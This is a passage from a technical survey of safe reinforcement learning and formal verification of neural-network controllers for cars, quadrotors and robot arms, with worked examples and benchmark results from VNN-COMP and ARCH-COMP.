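That is harmless in a video game. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) point out in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* that the algorithm guarantees a good policy only in the long run, and on a real machine the policies it tries along the way can break the machine or hurt someone. A car that explored with random actions would almost certainly crash. The finished policy can also fail in conditions missing from its training. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, call the first problem safe exploration and the second safe execution.

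Early projects improvised protection during training. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, list a human pilot ready to take over a helicopter, an empty test track for a car and a safety net around a quadrotor.

### A budget for crashes

Constrained reinforcement learning adds a limit on cost to the usual goal of maximising reward:

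$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k r(x_k,u_k)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k c(x_k,u_k)\Big] \le B$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $c$ is a cost for violating the safety requirement, $B$ is the budget, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many runs, so the constraint does not guarantee that any single run stays within the budget.

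Suppose a crash has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and the budget is 0.001 per trip (ignoring $\gamma$). One policy never crashes and takes ten minutes. Another follows other cars more closely, takes nine minutes, and crashes once in a thousand trips. If the reward favours speed, an algorithm that works perfectly will choose the second policy. Over 100,000 trips, that policy will crash about 100 times without exceeding the budget.

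In theory, a cost budget of zero would rule out a policy that occasionally crashes. But the algorithm estimates the average cost from samples, and a policy that crashes once in 100,000 trips will usually complete a thousand test trips without crashing, so its estimated cost will be zero.

Shields block individual actions instead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) constructs a shield automatically from a temporal-logic requirement. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions before each decision or correct a chosen action that would violate the requirement. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes shields, which work on a simplified model with finitely many states, from safety filters, which work directly on the original, often continuous states.

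### Exploring with a model that is still being learned

A filter needs a model of the machine to block unsafe actions, but the controller may be learned because nobody has a good model. The usual solution is to start with a wide disturbance bound and tighten it as data arrives.

The car is again travelling at 20 m/s, and its brakes actually deliver 6 m/s². If the engineers know only that braking lies between 4 and 8 m/s², the filter must be designed for 4 m/s² and keep a gap of 50 m. After some test stops on an open road, the range might narrow to between 5.5 and 6.5 m/s². The required gap then falls to 36.4 m, and every state between 36.4 m and 50 m joins the safe set. But if a few unusually good stops wrongly suggest a range of 6.3 to 6.9 m/s², the computed safe set will include a gap of 32 m, which is too short for the car to stop.

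Berkenkamp and colleagues built this process around a Lyapunov function $v$, the energy-like quantity that falls as a system settles. Their algorithm models the unknown part of the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. It then checks a grid of states for

$$\bar v_n\big(x,\pi(x)\big) < v(x) - L\tau$$

where $\bar v_n$ is the highest plausible value of $v$ at the next step after $n$ measurements. The term $L\tau$ is a margin for the states between grid points. If every grid state with $v \le c$ passes, that whole region is safe to explore. The algorithm takes its next measurement where it is most uncertain, choosing only among actions that keep the system in the region. As the uncertainty shrinks, $\bar v_n$ falls, more states pass, and $c$ can grow.

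With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated safe region stays inside the true one throughout learning. This guarantee requires a starting policy that already works near the resting point, a known Lyapunov function, and error bars that hold at all states simultaneously. In simulation, the algorithm began with a pendulum model that had too little mass and no friction, and it enlarged the safe region over 50 measurements without letting the pendulum fall. For speed, however, the experiment used narrower error bars that are meant to hold only at each state separately.

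Fisac and colleagues tried a related idea on real quadrotors, with a Hamilton-Jacobi filter over two variables, height and vertical speed. In the first experiment, the learned controller started with all its weights at zero, so the quadrotor initially fell. At the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust and stopped the fall before the quadrotor hit the floor. After about 60 seconds, the controller was roughly following its target heights, one of them only 10 cm off the ground, and the quadrotor had never crashed.

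The filter slowed learning because it intervened constantly for about the first 40 seconds, and flight data recorded during an override is weak evidence of what the learner's own commands would have done.

In the second experiment, the filter began with a disturbance bound of ±1.5 m/s² and recomputed its safe set from flight data. The set based on the first 10 seconds was too permissive. The system detected that the measured disturbances kept approaching the edge of the new bound, and it kept the quadrotor away from the ground until it switched to a set based on 20 seconds of data. In a third experiment, a fan created wind that the model did not include. The quadrotor avoided the windy region when the system ran the same check on the model, but hit the ground repeatedly when the filter ran without the check.

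### The 2025 theorem

Oh and colleagues asked whether learning behind a filter limits how well the policy can eventually perform. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest safe set, and let $U_{\text{safe}}(x)$ be the actions from state $x$ after which every possible next state lies in $\Omega^*$. A perfect filter $\phi$ is the least restrictive filter from the previous section. Inside $\Omega^*$, it leaves every action in $U_{\text{safe}}(x)$ unchanged and replaces any other action with one from that set.

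In the filtered decision process, this filter is part of the environment, so the policy needs no information about it. When the policy outputs $u$, the machine carries out $\phi(x,u)$, and the policy receives the reward for the executed action.

The theorem makes three claims, provided training starts inside $\Omega^*$, rewards are bounded, and neither the dynamics, the rewards nor the filter change over time:

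1. The system never leaves $\Omega^*$ during training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges on the filtered one.
3. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in the filtered process is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy in the real one, as long as the same filter stays on.

The first claim follows from the argument in the previous section. The second holds because the filtered process is also a decision process with fixed rules. The algorithm's other requirements, such as enough exploration, must still be met in the filtered process.

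For the third, suppose a car can accelerate, hold its speed or brake, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and that accelerating would take it out of the safe set. A filter that replaces unsafe actions with braking changes the rewards to 1, 2 and 1. The best available reward is 2, exactly what the best safe action earns. The general proof does this for every state and includes future rewards:

$$\max_{u \in U}\big\{r(x,\phi(x,u)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\big\} = \max_{u \in U_{\text{safe}}(x)}\big\{r(x,u) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\big\}$$

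Here $V(x')$ is the value of the next state. The two sides are equal because passing all actions through a perfect filter produces exactly the safe actions. Each side is a rule for updating an estimate of $V$, and because $\gamma$ is below 1, repeating the rule leads to the same answer from any starting estimate. The two processes therefore have the same best values. A policy behind the filter also carries out the same actions in both processes, so it earns the same reward.

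The example also shows why the filter has to be there during training. A policy trained without it learns to accelerate for a reward of 3. If engineers add the filter afterwards, the filter replaces acceleration with braking, and the car gets a reward of 1 instead of 2.

"Without losing performance" means relative to the best safe policy; an unsafe policy might still earn more reward. The theorem also doesn't limit how long learning takes, so it is consistent with the slow start of Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor.

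### What happened in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. A small wheeled robot had to reach a goal among four pillars in one task, and drive fast around a circle inside a square wall in the other. Its sensors gave 72 numbers in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many for a Hamilton-Jacobi grid, so the team trained a neural network to supply a fallback policy and an approximate safety value. They built two filters from it. One simulated the fallback for up to 100 steps to check whether the robot could come almost to a standstill. The other used only the approximate value.

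The simulating filter allowed no violations in either task over five training runs each, or 1.25 million steps in total. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. Of the unfiltered methods, CPO, a constrained reinforcement learning algorithm, had more violations in the goal task, while a standard algorithm whose episodes ended at each violation had more in the circle task.

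Both filtered policies earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. In the circle task, the policy with the simulating filter learned fastest and earned the most reward, probably because the filter kept the robot from wasting time on attempts that ended at the wall.

These results are encouraging, but the figure of zero applies only to the task policy's training. The fallback had already trained for two million steps, at least 13 times as many as each task policy. The simulating filter could also use the simulator itself as its model, which no physical robot can do. This filter may also reject some safe actions, so the theorem's third claim doesn't strictly apply to it.

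### When the filter is only approximate

Hsu and colleagues write that a perfect filter can't be computed in practice for most robots of interest. If a filter is too cautious but still keeps the system in some smaller safe set, the same proof still holds with fewer actions, and the policy approaches the best reward those actions allow. In the example, the best possible reward would be 1 if the filter also blocked holding speed. If the filter is too permissive, the first claim no longer holds and the machine can crash.

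The theorem requires the filter to stay fixed, so it doesn't cover a filter that improves with data, like the quadrotor's. It also requires a safe set to exist. If the wind model is a bell curve, arbitrarily strong gusts have some small probability, so there may be no state from which the system is safe with certainty.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, build an approximate filter by training one neural network to estimate the worst future violation after each action and a second to correct actions based on that estimate. They state that the theorem doesn't guarantee the safety of the resulting controller. On a version of the circle task, the controller earned an average reward of 19.2 with no violations. The reward fell to 9.0 when the policy trained without allowing for the filter's corrections, much as we would expect from the three-action example.

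In another experiment, a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints had to walk without entering protected areas. It stayed out of them in 99.95% of 4,096 runs and kept 97% of the unfiltered policy's reward. The failures, about two in total, were avoidable because the robot started at rest and could have stood still. A much simpler hand-designed barrier function reached 99.71% with almost the same reward.

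The learned filter's safety can also depend heavily on the penalty weight that its training uses to balance small corrections against predicted harm. The trade-off between safety and performance has therefore moved from the policy's training to the filter's. In a simple task where the reward was highest outside the safe region, cutting the weight to a quarter of its value reduced the share of safe runs from 100% to 0.01%.

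FAITH also covers the case where no safe action is left, which the theorem excludes. The filter then looks for the action with the least predicted harm. The humanoid fell away from the protected area when a simulated push was too strong for it to recover from.

### Policies that never trained with the filter

Many robot policies learn by imitating human demonstrations, without a safety filter. When engineers add a filter at deployment, each intervention can push the robot into a situation that no demonstration covered.

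In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on two vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A real robot arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always blocking the direct path. A barrier-function filter located the obstacle by camera and corrected the arm's movements. Each entry in the table shows how often the arm finished the task without a collision in 20 runs.

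| Training and deployment | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T N1.5, sponge | GR00T N1.5, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct demonstrations, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct demonstrations, filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Paths around obstacles, filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The arm hit the obstacle in every run without the filter and in none with it, but policies trained on direct demonstrations usually got stuck when filtered. The π0.5 model closed the drawer in 45% of its unfiltered runs, despite the collisions, and in only 5% of its filtered runs.

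The remedy was more varied training data. All policies learned from the same number of demonstrations, but some of the demonstrators took curved or offset routes, or steered around obstacles in several ways. Huang and colleagues justify this with a short inequality. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of states in the direct demonstrations, $p_\nu$ the one in the varied demonstrations, and $p_S$ the one the robot encounters behind the filter. If a fraction $\beta$ of the data is varied, the distance $\mathrm{TV}$ between the mixed data and $p_S$ satisfies

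$$\mathrm{TV}(p_{\text{mix}},p_S) \le (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{TV}(p_0,p_S) + \beta\,\mathrm{TV}(p_\nu,p_S)$$

For example, if $\beta = 0.75$, as in the experiment, and the distances are 0.8 for direct data and 0.4 for varied data (both made up), the mixture is at most 0.5 away. The inequality treats $p_S$ as fixed, although a retrained policy moves differently and so triggers different interventions. It also doesn't prove that closer data leads to more completed tasks. The evidence for that comes from the experiment.

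The theorem requires the filter to be present during training, so these results don't contradict it. They show how much can go wrong when that condition fails, even if the filter prevents every collision. Training on varied demonstrations didn't remove the need for the filter. In the sponge task with the filter off, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of runs after training on varied paths, but in only 50% when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

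## Can a neural network controller be proved safe before it is used?

A neural network controller can sometimes be proved safe before it is used. Current tools can prove that a network with a few hundred neurons keeps a machine with up to about six state variables safe for a few seconds. If engineers can also supply a safe set, the proof can cover unlimited time. As long as its assumptions hold, such a proof makes a runtime filter unnecessary.

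Network verification and closed-loop verification prove different things. Network verification checks a single decision, testing whether the output stays within given bounds for every input in a given set. For a braking network, the requirement might be full braking whenever the gap is below 40 m. Closed-loop verification checks whether the car stays safe over the whole drive. A network that passes the first check can still fail the second. If it brakes fully at every gap below 40 m but lets the car reach that gap at 30 m/s, the car will crash because it needs 75 m to stop.

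### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The standard test case for network verification is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The test version has 45 neural networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers, that advise an aircraft which way to turn. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and motion of the aircraft and produces five scores, one for each possible piece of advice. The system issues the advice with the lowest score.

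A neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and applies the function $\text{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$. It is off when it outputs zero and on when it passes the sum along unchanged. For any given pattern of on and off neurons, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But 300 neurons have $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $10^{90}$, which is too many to check one by one.

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and three colleagues published Reluplex, an SMT solver for neural networks. An SMT solver determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. To prove a requirement, engineers give the solver the network together with the opposite of the requirement. If no values satisfy both, the requirement holds for every input. If some values do, they are a counterexample. Reluplex avoided checking most of the neurons' on-off patterns by fixing a neuron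 as on or off only when it had to.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) recall in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks took from seconds to days and some never finished. The test case has ten requirements. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 tasks. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per task. The requirement held in 139 tasks and failed in 47.

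### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

The fastest tools today work with bounds. Consider a tiny network with one neuron:

$$y = \text{relu}(x) - 0.5x, \qquad x \in [-1, 1]$$

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, bounds each term separately. Here $\text{relu}(x)$ lies in $[0, 1]$ and $-0.5x$ lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$, so $y$ must lie in $[-0.5, 1.5]$. This range is correct but too wide, because $y$ could reach 1.5 only if $x$ were 1 in the first term and −1 in the second.

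A linear relaxation keeps $x$ in the formula. Between −1 and 1, the relu function lies above zero and below the straight line that joins its endpoints:

$$0 \le \text{relu}(x) \le 0.5x + 0.5$$

Subtracting $0.5x$ throughout gives $-0.5x \le y \le 0.5$. The $x$ cancels on the right, and the left side is never below −0.5, so the bounds on $y$ shrink to $[-0.5, 0.5]$.

Splitting the problem at $x = 0$ makes the bounds exact. The neuron is off on the left half, where $y = -0.5x$, and on on the right half, where $y = 0.5x$, so $y$ lies in $[0, 0.5]$ on both halves. If the requirement were that $y$ never be negative, only this last method would have proved it.

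Modern tools can sometimes avoid the split by replacing the zero lower line with a sloped one. Any line $\alpha x$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 stays below the relu function, and choosing $\alpha = 0.5$ proves $y \ge 0$. Tools search for good slopes with the same kind of gradient method that trains networks. With more neurons, a split may still be needed even with the best slopes. For example, $\text{relu}(x) - \text{relu}(x - 0.5)$ never exceeds 0.5 on this interval, but the best slope only proves a limit of 0.75. Splitting at $x = 0$ lowers the proven limit to 0.5.

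Bound propagation applies these relaxations layer by layer until it has linear bounds on the network's output. Branch-and-bound adds the splitting:

1. Compute bounds for the whole set of inputs.
2. If the bounds satisfy the requirement, this set is finished.
3. If the tool finds an input that violates the requirement, stop and report it.
4. Otherwise, split the problem in two and repeat the procedure on each half.

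The split can divide an input's range or separate one neuron's on and off cases. The number of pieces can double with every round of splits, but a graphics processor can work on many at once.

### What network verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP 2026 compared 13 tools on 3,373 tasks in its main track. Most of the tasks involve image classifiers and other networks that don't control anything. These were the four tools that solved the most:

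| Tool | Tasks solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (94%) | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 (79%) | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78%) | 94 |

Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 requirements for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of the requirements only allowed a single pixel to change. It proved only 123 of 200 requirements for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. It solved 38 of 60 tasks in a set that deliberately included some it had previously failed to finish.

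The wrong answers matter more than the unsolved tasks, because a false proof is worse than no proof. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer. Agate, an early prototype, gave the most, 955, partly because a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. The scoring rules give 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one.

Even so, some false proofs could go unnoticed. For most tasks nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers usually discover a false proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported that all 200 requirements for the vision transformers hold, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove. No other tool found a counterexample, but the benchmark's creators had removed most tasks that had one, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. α,β-CROWN's only penalty came on a benchmark designed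 to hide counterexamples from the usual searches. Rounding errors in the tools' own arithmetic can also cause false proofs. Ladner and colleagues would like every tool to eventually supply proofs that a separate program can check.

### Following the closed loop

To verify a closed loop, a tool calculates where the system could be after each time step. It starts with a set of initial states $\hat X_0$ and computes a series of sets that satisfy

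$$\hat X_{k+1} \supseteq \{ f(x, \pi(x), d) : x \in \hat X_k,\ d \in D \}$$

At each step, the tool bounds the network's actions for every state in the current set. It then applies those actions and the disturbances to the dynamics and encloses all the resulting states in a simple shape, such as a box. If none of these sets overlaps the failure set, the system is safe for the steps computed. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the computed set is usually larger than the exact reachable set.

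Suppose a car starts within 1 m of the centre of its lane, and a network steers it so that its offset halves at every step:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k, \qquad u_k = -0.5x_k$$

The car is safe, but a tool that uses boxes tracks only the range of the offset, $[-1, 1]$, and the range of the correction, $[-0.5, 0.5]$. It loses the information that a car on the right always steers left, so it computes $[-1.5, 1.5]$ for the next offset, and the box grows by half at every step. If the failure set begins 2 m from the centre, the proof fails at the second step, when the box extends to 2.25 m but the actual offset is at most 25 cm. After ten steps the box extends to 58 m, while the car is within a millimetre of the centre.

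Splitting the initial set into 100 pieces and following each one separately only delays the proof's failure from step 2 to step 14, because every piece still grows by half per step. As state variables are added, the number of pieces grows as quickly as the number of points in a Hamilton-Jacobi grid.

A better remedy is to keep each state as a formula in $x_0$. Here $x_1 = 0.5x_0$ and $x_2 = 0.25x_0$, so the bounds shrink as they should. But real networks and physics are not linear, so each step needs a relaxation, and the errors accumulate.

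Boxes also overestimate the set of states when it rotates, as it does when a vehicle turns. A square turned through 45 degrees needs a box 41% wider than the original square. If the tool replaces the shape with a new box after each turn, the box is four times as wide as the original square after four turns.

### CLIPPER

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tackle this problem in *Closing the Loop* with a tool called CLIPPER. It bounds the nonlinear parts of the physics above and below with linear functions, as network verifiers do for neurons. CLIPPER can then treat the network and the physics over all the time steps as one long calculation and propagate bounds through the whole of it.

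By default, CLIPPER bounds the state with a box at each step, which takes little computation. If a check fails, it computes linear bounds in terms of the initial state, which preserves the connection between the car's offset and its steering. It can also split the state at any time step, while ordinary network verification splits only the starting set. On two benchmarks with 96 pieces each, splitting at later steps as well made the final reachable set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only at the start.

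The tests used 12 tasks from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verifying systems with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes that edition, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the next one. The requirement holds in eight of the 12 tasks. On those eight, the table compares CLIPPER with OvertPoly, an earlier tool from the same group, and CORA, the strongest competitor. Times are in seconds.

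| Task | State variables | Hidden neurons | Steps | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 12 | 60 |
| Cart with a rotating actuator | 4 | 300 | 20 | 0.7 | 562 | 2 |
| Simple car model | 4 | 500 | 50 | 79 | 3,941 | 13 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 192 | 30 | 3.5 | Unsupported | Failed |
| Robot navigation, standard network | 4 | 128 | 30 | 865 | Unsupported | 265 |
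| Robot navigation, robust network | 4 | 128 | 30 | 106 | Unsupported | 7 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | Failed | Unsupported | Failed |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | Failed | Unsupported | Failed |

The requirement is false in the other four tasks, so the tools were compared on computing the reachable sets. CLIPPER did this for all four, for a total of 10 of the 12 tasks. Overall, CORA solved eight tasks, immrax seven, and the remaining three tools four each. No tool solved the quadrotor or the docking task.

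CORA was faster on the simple car model and the navigation tasks, probably because it uses shapes that are more flexible than boxes and handle rotation better. Training also affected how easy the navigation networks were to verify. Both tools verified the robust network, which was trained on deliberately disturbed inputs, much faster than the standard one.

These proofs are narrow. In the cruise control task, the two cars start 79 to 100 m apart at just over 30 m/s, and the car in front brakes at about 2 m/s². The proof shows that for the next five seconds, the gap stays above 10 m plus the distance the rear car travels in 1.4 seconds. It doesn't cover harder braking or anything after those five seconds. All the tools analysed a simplified model of the physics that advances in discrete time steps, so the proofs don't cover what happens between steps.

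Akinwande and colleagues conclude that most of the error that mattered came from the physical model. CLIPPER splits whichever neuron or state variable it estimates would tighten its bounds the most, and on these benchmarks it never chose a neuron. For the simple car model, only 7 of the 500 neurons could be either on or off during the first pass, so the network was already almost linear over the states in question.

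That may be true only of small controllers. On a camera-based emergency braking system, CLIPPER settled 1,116 of the 3,868 cases that an earlier method had left open, and its developers expect the rest to also need splits on neurons.

### Proofs without a time limit

The lane example has a much simpler proof. It is enough to show that one step from a safe set, here all offsets between −1 and 1 m, always lands back in the set. Treating the whole set as a single box fails, because the computed range after one step is $[-1.5, 1.5]$. But if the tool splits the set at zero, a car with an offset in $[0, 1]$ makes a correction in $[-0.5, 0]$ and ends up in $[-0.5, 1]$. By symmetry, a car with an offset in $[-1, 0]$ ends up in $[-1, 0.5]$. Both results lie inside the original set, so a car that starts within 1 m of the centre always stays within 1 m of it.

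One split has done what 100 pieces could not, because each check starts from the original set instead of the previous step's overestimate.

Zhou and Tripakis (2023) automate this kind of argument in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. Their algorithm divides a candidate set into pieces and uses a network verifier to bound the controller's actions on each piece. An SMT solver then checks that, given the physics, any action within those bounds keeps the system in the set. If the check fails, the algorithm rejects the candidate if it finds that the whole piece leaves the set, and otherwise splits the piece and tries again. It handled networks with two layers of 1,024 neurons in seconds, while checking the network and the physics in one formula hit the one-hour limit for every network larger than two layers of 56 neurons.

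The algorithm may keep splitting forever, although it never did in the tests. The larger limitation is that someone has to supply the set. Engineers can derive the set by hand if the physics is simple enough, or train another network to represent it.

### Proving a rule and checking the network against it

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) took the first route in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. They studied a car on a single-lane highway whose network chooses between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. Their proof uses differential dynamic logic, a language for programs that contain differential equations, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The safety statement has the form

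$$\text{start} \rightarrow [(\text{control};\ \text{physics})^*]\ \text{no collision}$$

The star means "repeat any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula therefore means that if the cars start in a permitted state, they never collide, no matter how many times control and physics alternate.

The proof models the controller as a rule that permits any action satisfying a certain condition, rather than as the network itself, so it covers every controller that obeys the rule. Prebet and colleagues illustrate this with a car that can set its velocity $v$ instantly and must keep its position $p$ above zero. If the car makes a new decision at least every $T$ seconds, the condition is $p + Tv > 0$. With $T = 0.5$ s and $p = 3$ m, the car may reverse at 5 m/s but not at 7 m/s. Every permitted choice keeps $p$ above zero until the next decision, when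 the same argument applies.

For the highway car, the condition compares where the two cars would stop:

$$g > \frac{v_e^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_o^2}{2b_{\max}} + c$$

Here $g$ is the gap, $v_e$ is the car's own speed and $b_{\min}$ is the weakest full braking it can count on. The car ahead has speed $v_o$ and can brake at up to $b_{\max}$. The last term, $c$, is the extra distance needed because the car may not be able to change its action for another $T$ seconds. It is zero if the car is already braking at $b_{\min}$ or harder. If the car has acceleration $a \ge 0$, then

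$$c = \left(\frac{a}{b_{\min}} + 1\right)\left(\frac{aT^2}{2} + v_eT\right)$$

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with $b_{\min} = 5$ m/s², $b_{\max} = 6$ m/s² and $T = 0.5$ s. Braking requires a gap of more than 6.7 m, holding speed requires 16.7 m, and accelerating at 2 m/s² requires 21 m. At a gap of 10 m, braking is therefore the only permitted action.

The proof uses symbols for all of these quantities, so engineers can insert the values for a different car without redoing the proof. The reaction time and braking force can also vary within their bounds during the drive.

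The remaining check covers only a single decision. If the network never chooses a forbidden action from any state in the safe set, the car never hits the one ahead, however long the trip. Prebet and colleagues trained a network in a highway simulator and checked it with NCubeV, a tool that can handle the squared speeds in the condition.

The network failed the check, which took 3.6 hours and found thousands of regions with forbidden actions. In the simulator's default setting, the counterexamples led to 538 crashes, and braking would have prevented at least some of them. A second version, meant as an improvement, was also unsafe. The proof of the rule was still useful, because the same condition can serve as the monitor in a safety filter. The condition can also restrict the network to its most likely permitted action, which interferes less than switching to a fallback.

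Even a network that passed would have been safe only under the model's assumptions. The network could observe up to three additional cars, and the check assumed that each car ahead was slower than the one in front of it. The simulator also differed from its written specification. In the networks supplied with the case study, the "brake" action lowered a target speed by 5 m/s instead of applying the brakes. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by accelerating towards 15 m/s. The proof did not apply to those networks, so Prebet and colleagues had to train their own.

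In 2025, most network verifiers could not handle nonlinear conditions like this one, and their common input format could not express them. The format's 2026 version supports them. VNN-COMP 2026 included 50 tasks on nonlinear adaptive cruise control, and α,β-CROWN solved them all, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples.

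## What if the safe region itself has to be learned?

For systems with many state variables, engineers can train a neural network to represent the safe set. Until the network is checked, the set it has learned is only a guess, however well the network did in training. Exact checks have succeeded mostly on systems with a few variables, and for larger systems the evidence is usually statistical.

Hamilton-Jacobi grids can handle only about six state variables. Three cars that have to avoid one another already exceed that limit, with nine variables if each car has a position in the plane and a heading. In *Reachability Barrier Networks*, Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025) trained a network on this problem in about seven hours.

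A small error in a learned safe set can cause a collision. The braking car needs 33.3 m to stop from 20 m/s. Suppose a network puts the edge of the safe set at 33.2 m. A filter that brakes only at that edge will brake 13 cm too late on every approach, and the car will hit the stopped vehicle at 1.3 m/s.

### Training against counterexamples

Designers usually train the network on the certificate's own conditions. For a barrier function $h$ and a fixed policy, the training penalty adds up the violations at sampled states:

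$$\sum_{x \in S_0} \max\{0, -h(x)\} + \sum_{x \in S_F} \max\{0, h(x) + \varepsilon\} + \sum_{x \in S_+} \max\{0, -\dot h(x) - \alpha h(x)\}$$

$S_0$ contains sampled starting states, $S_F$ sampled failure states, and $S_+$ sampled states with $h \ge 0$. The small margin $\varepsilon$ keeps $h$ clearly negative in the failure set. Without the first sum, a function that is negative everywhere would satisfy the other two conditions, leaving the safe set empty.

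A penalty of zero covers only the sampled states, so the designers add a search:

1. Train the network until the penalty on the samples is zero or close to it.
2. Search the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
3. If the search finds one, add it to the samples and return to step 1.
4. If the search proves that there is none, stop.

Suppose the car's barrier function is $h = g - cv^2$ and only $c$ has to be learned. Full braking at 6 m/s² gives $\dot h = -v + 12cv$. With $c = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 1$ per second, the condition fails at 20 m/s only for gaps between 20 and 28 m, so samples at 40 m and 60 m miss the failure. A search finds a bad state at, say, 22 m, and retraining raises $c$. At $c = 0.08$, the bad gaps run only from 32 to 32.8 m, a range that random samples will usually miss but an exact search will still find. The loop of searching and retraining ends once $c$ is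 at least 1/12. At 1/12, $cv^2$ is the true stopping distance, and larger values of $c$ are more cautious.

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) used this loop to train a controller and its certificate together, with an SMT solver to search for counterexamples. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) added random points near each counterexample so that the network learned more from every search. Some designers also compress the trained network into a smaller one before the check, which *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes as a way to make verification easier.

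A counterexample-guided loop may never finish. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) ran one on a population model. It took 47.5 seconds with two variables but had not converged after 12 hours with three.

### What a passed check proves

For stability, the certificate is a Lyapunov function, here called $W$. With the resting point at zero and a checked region $D$ around it, the conditions are

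$$W(0) = 0, \qquad W(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \dot W(x) < 0 \quad \text{for every other } x \in D$$

If the conditions on $W$ hold throughout $D$, the system converges to the resting point from every state in a set $\{x : W(x) \le c\}$ that fits inside $D$. This set is often much smaller than $D$. Suppose $W = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ meets the conditions on a square that extends from −1 to 1 in both directions. The proof then covers the disc of radius 1, which is 79% of the square. From a corner, $W$ falls at first, but the path can leave through a side of the square into a region where the conditions have not been checked. With six variables, the corresponding ball fills 8% of the box.

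Many tools also prove slightly less than the full conditions. *Neural Lyapunov Control* doesn't check a small ball around the resting point, so a pass shows that the system gets close to that point but not that it settles there. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five earlier pipelines on 51 systems in total. The pipelines found certificates for 19 systems under their own conditions, but only 11 of those passed when rechecked under the exact conditions. The other eight systems may still be stable or safe, but their certificates don't prove it.

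Cao and colleagues ask a language model for a short formula instead of training a network for each system. They reject the formula if sampled states violate a condition, and otherwise require every condition to be proved, either by an SMT solver or in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In one example with two state variables, the model proposed $1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$ as the barrier function. SMT solvers proved three of the four conditions but timed out on the last, which contained a cosine. The model then proved that condition in Lean on its third attempt. The method produced verified certificates for 81 of 105 systems.

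Exact checks can handle far larger systems if the dynamics have the right structure. If full braking from 40 m at 20 m/s is safe, it is also safe from any longer gap or lower speed, so one simulation covers a range of states. Alavi and colleagues use this property, called monotonicity. In a monotone system, if one state starts higher than another in every variable, it stays at least as high in every variable. They build the network so that it is monotone too, divide the state space into boxes, and check only the boxes' extreme corners. They obtained a certificate for a model of 1,000 road segments in about nine minutes and for a network of 13,659 oscillators in about 13 minutes.

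Steering does not fit this pattern, because being further left is neither better nor worse in itself. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be made part of a larger monotone one, but they report results only for systems that are already monotone. The method also relies on the simulator being accurate.

### DeepReach

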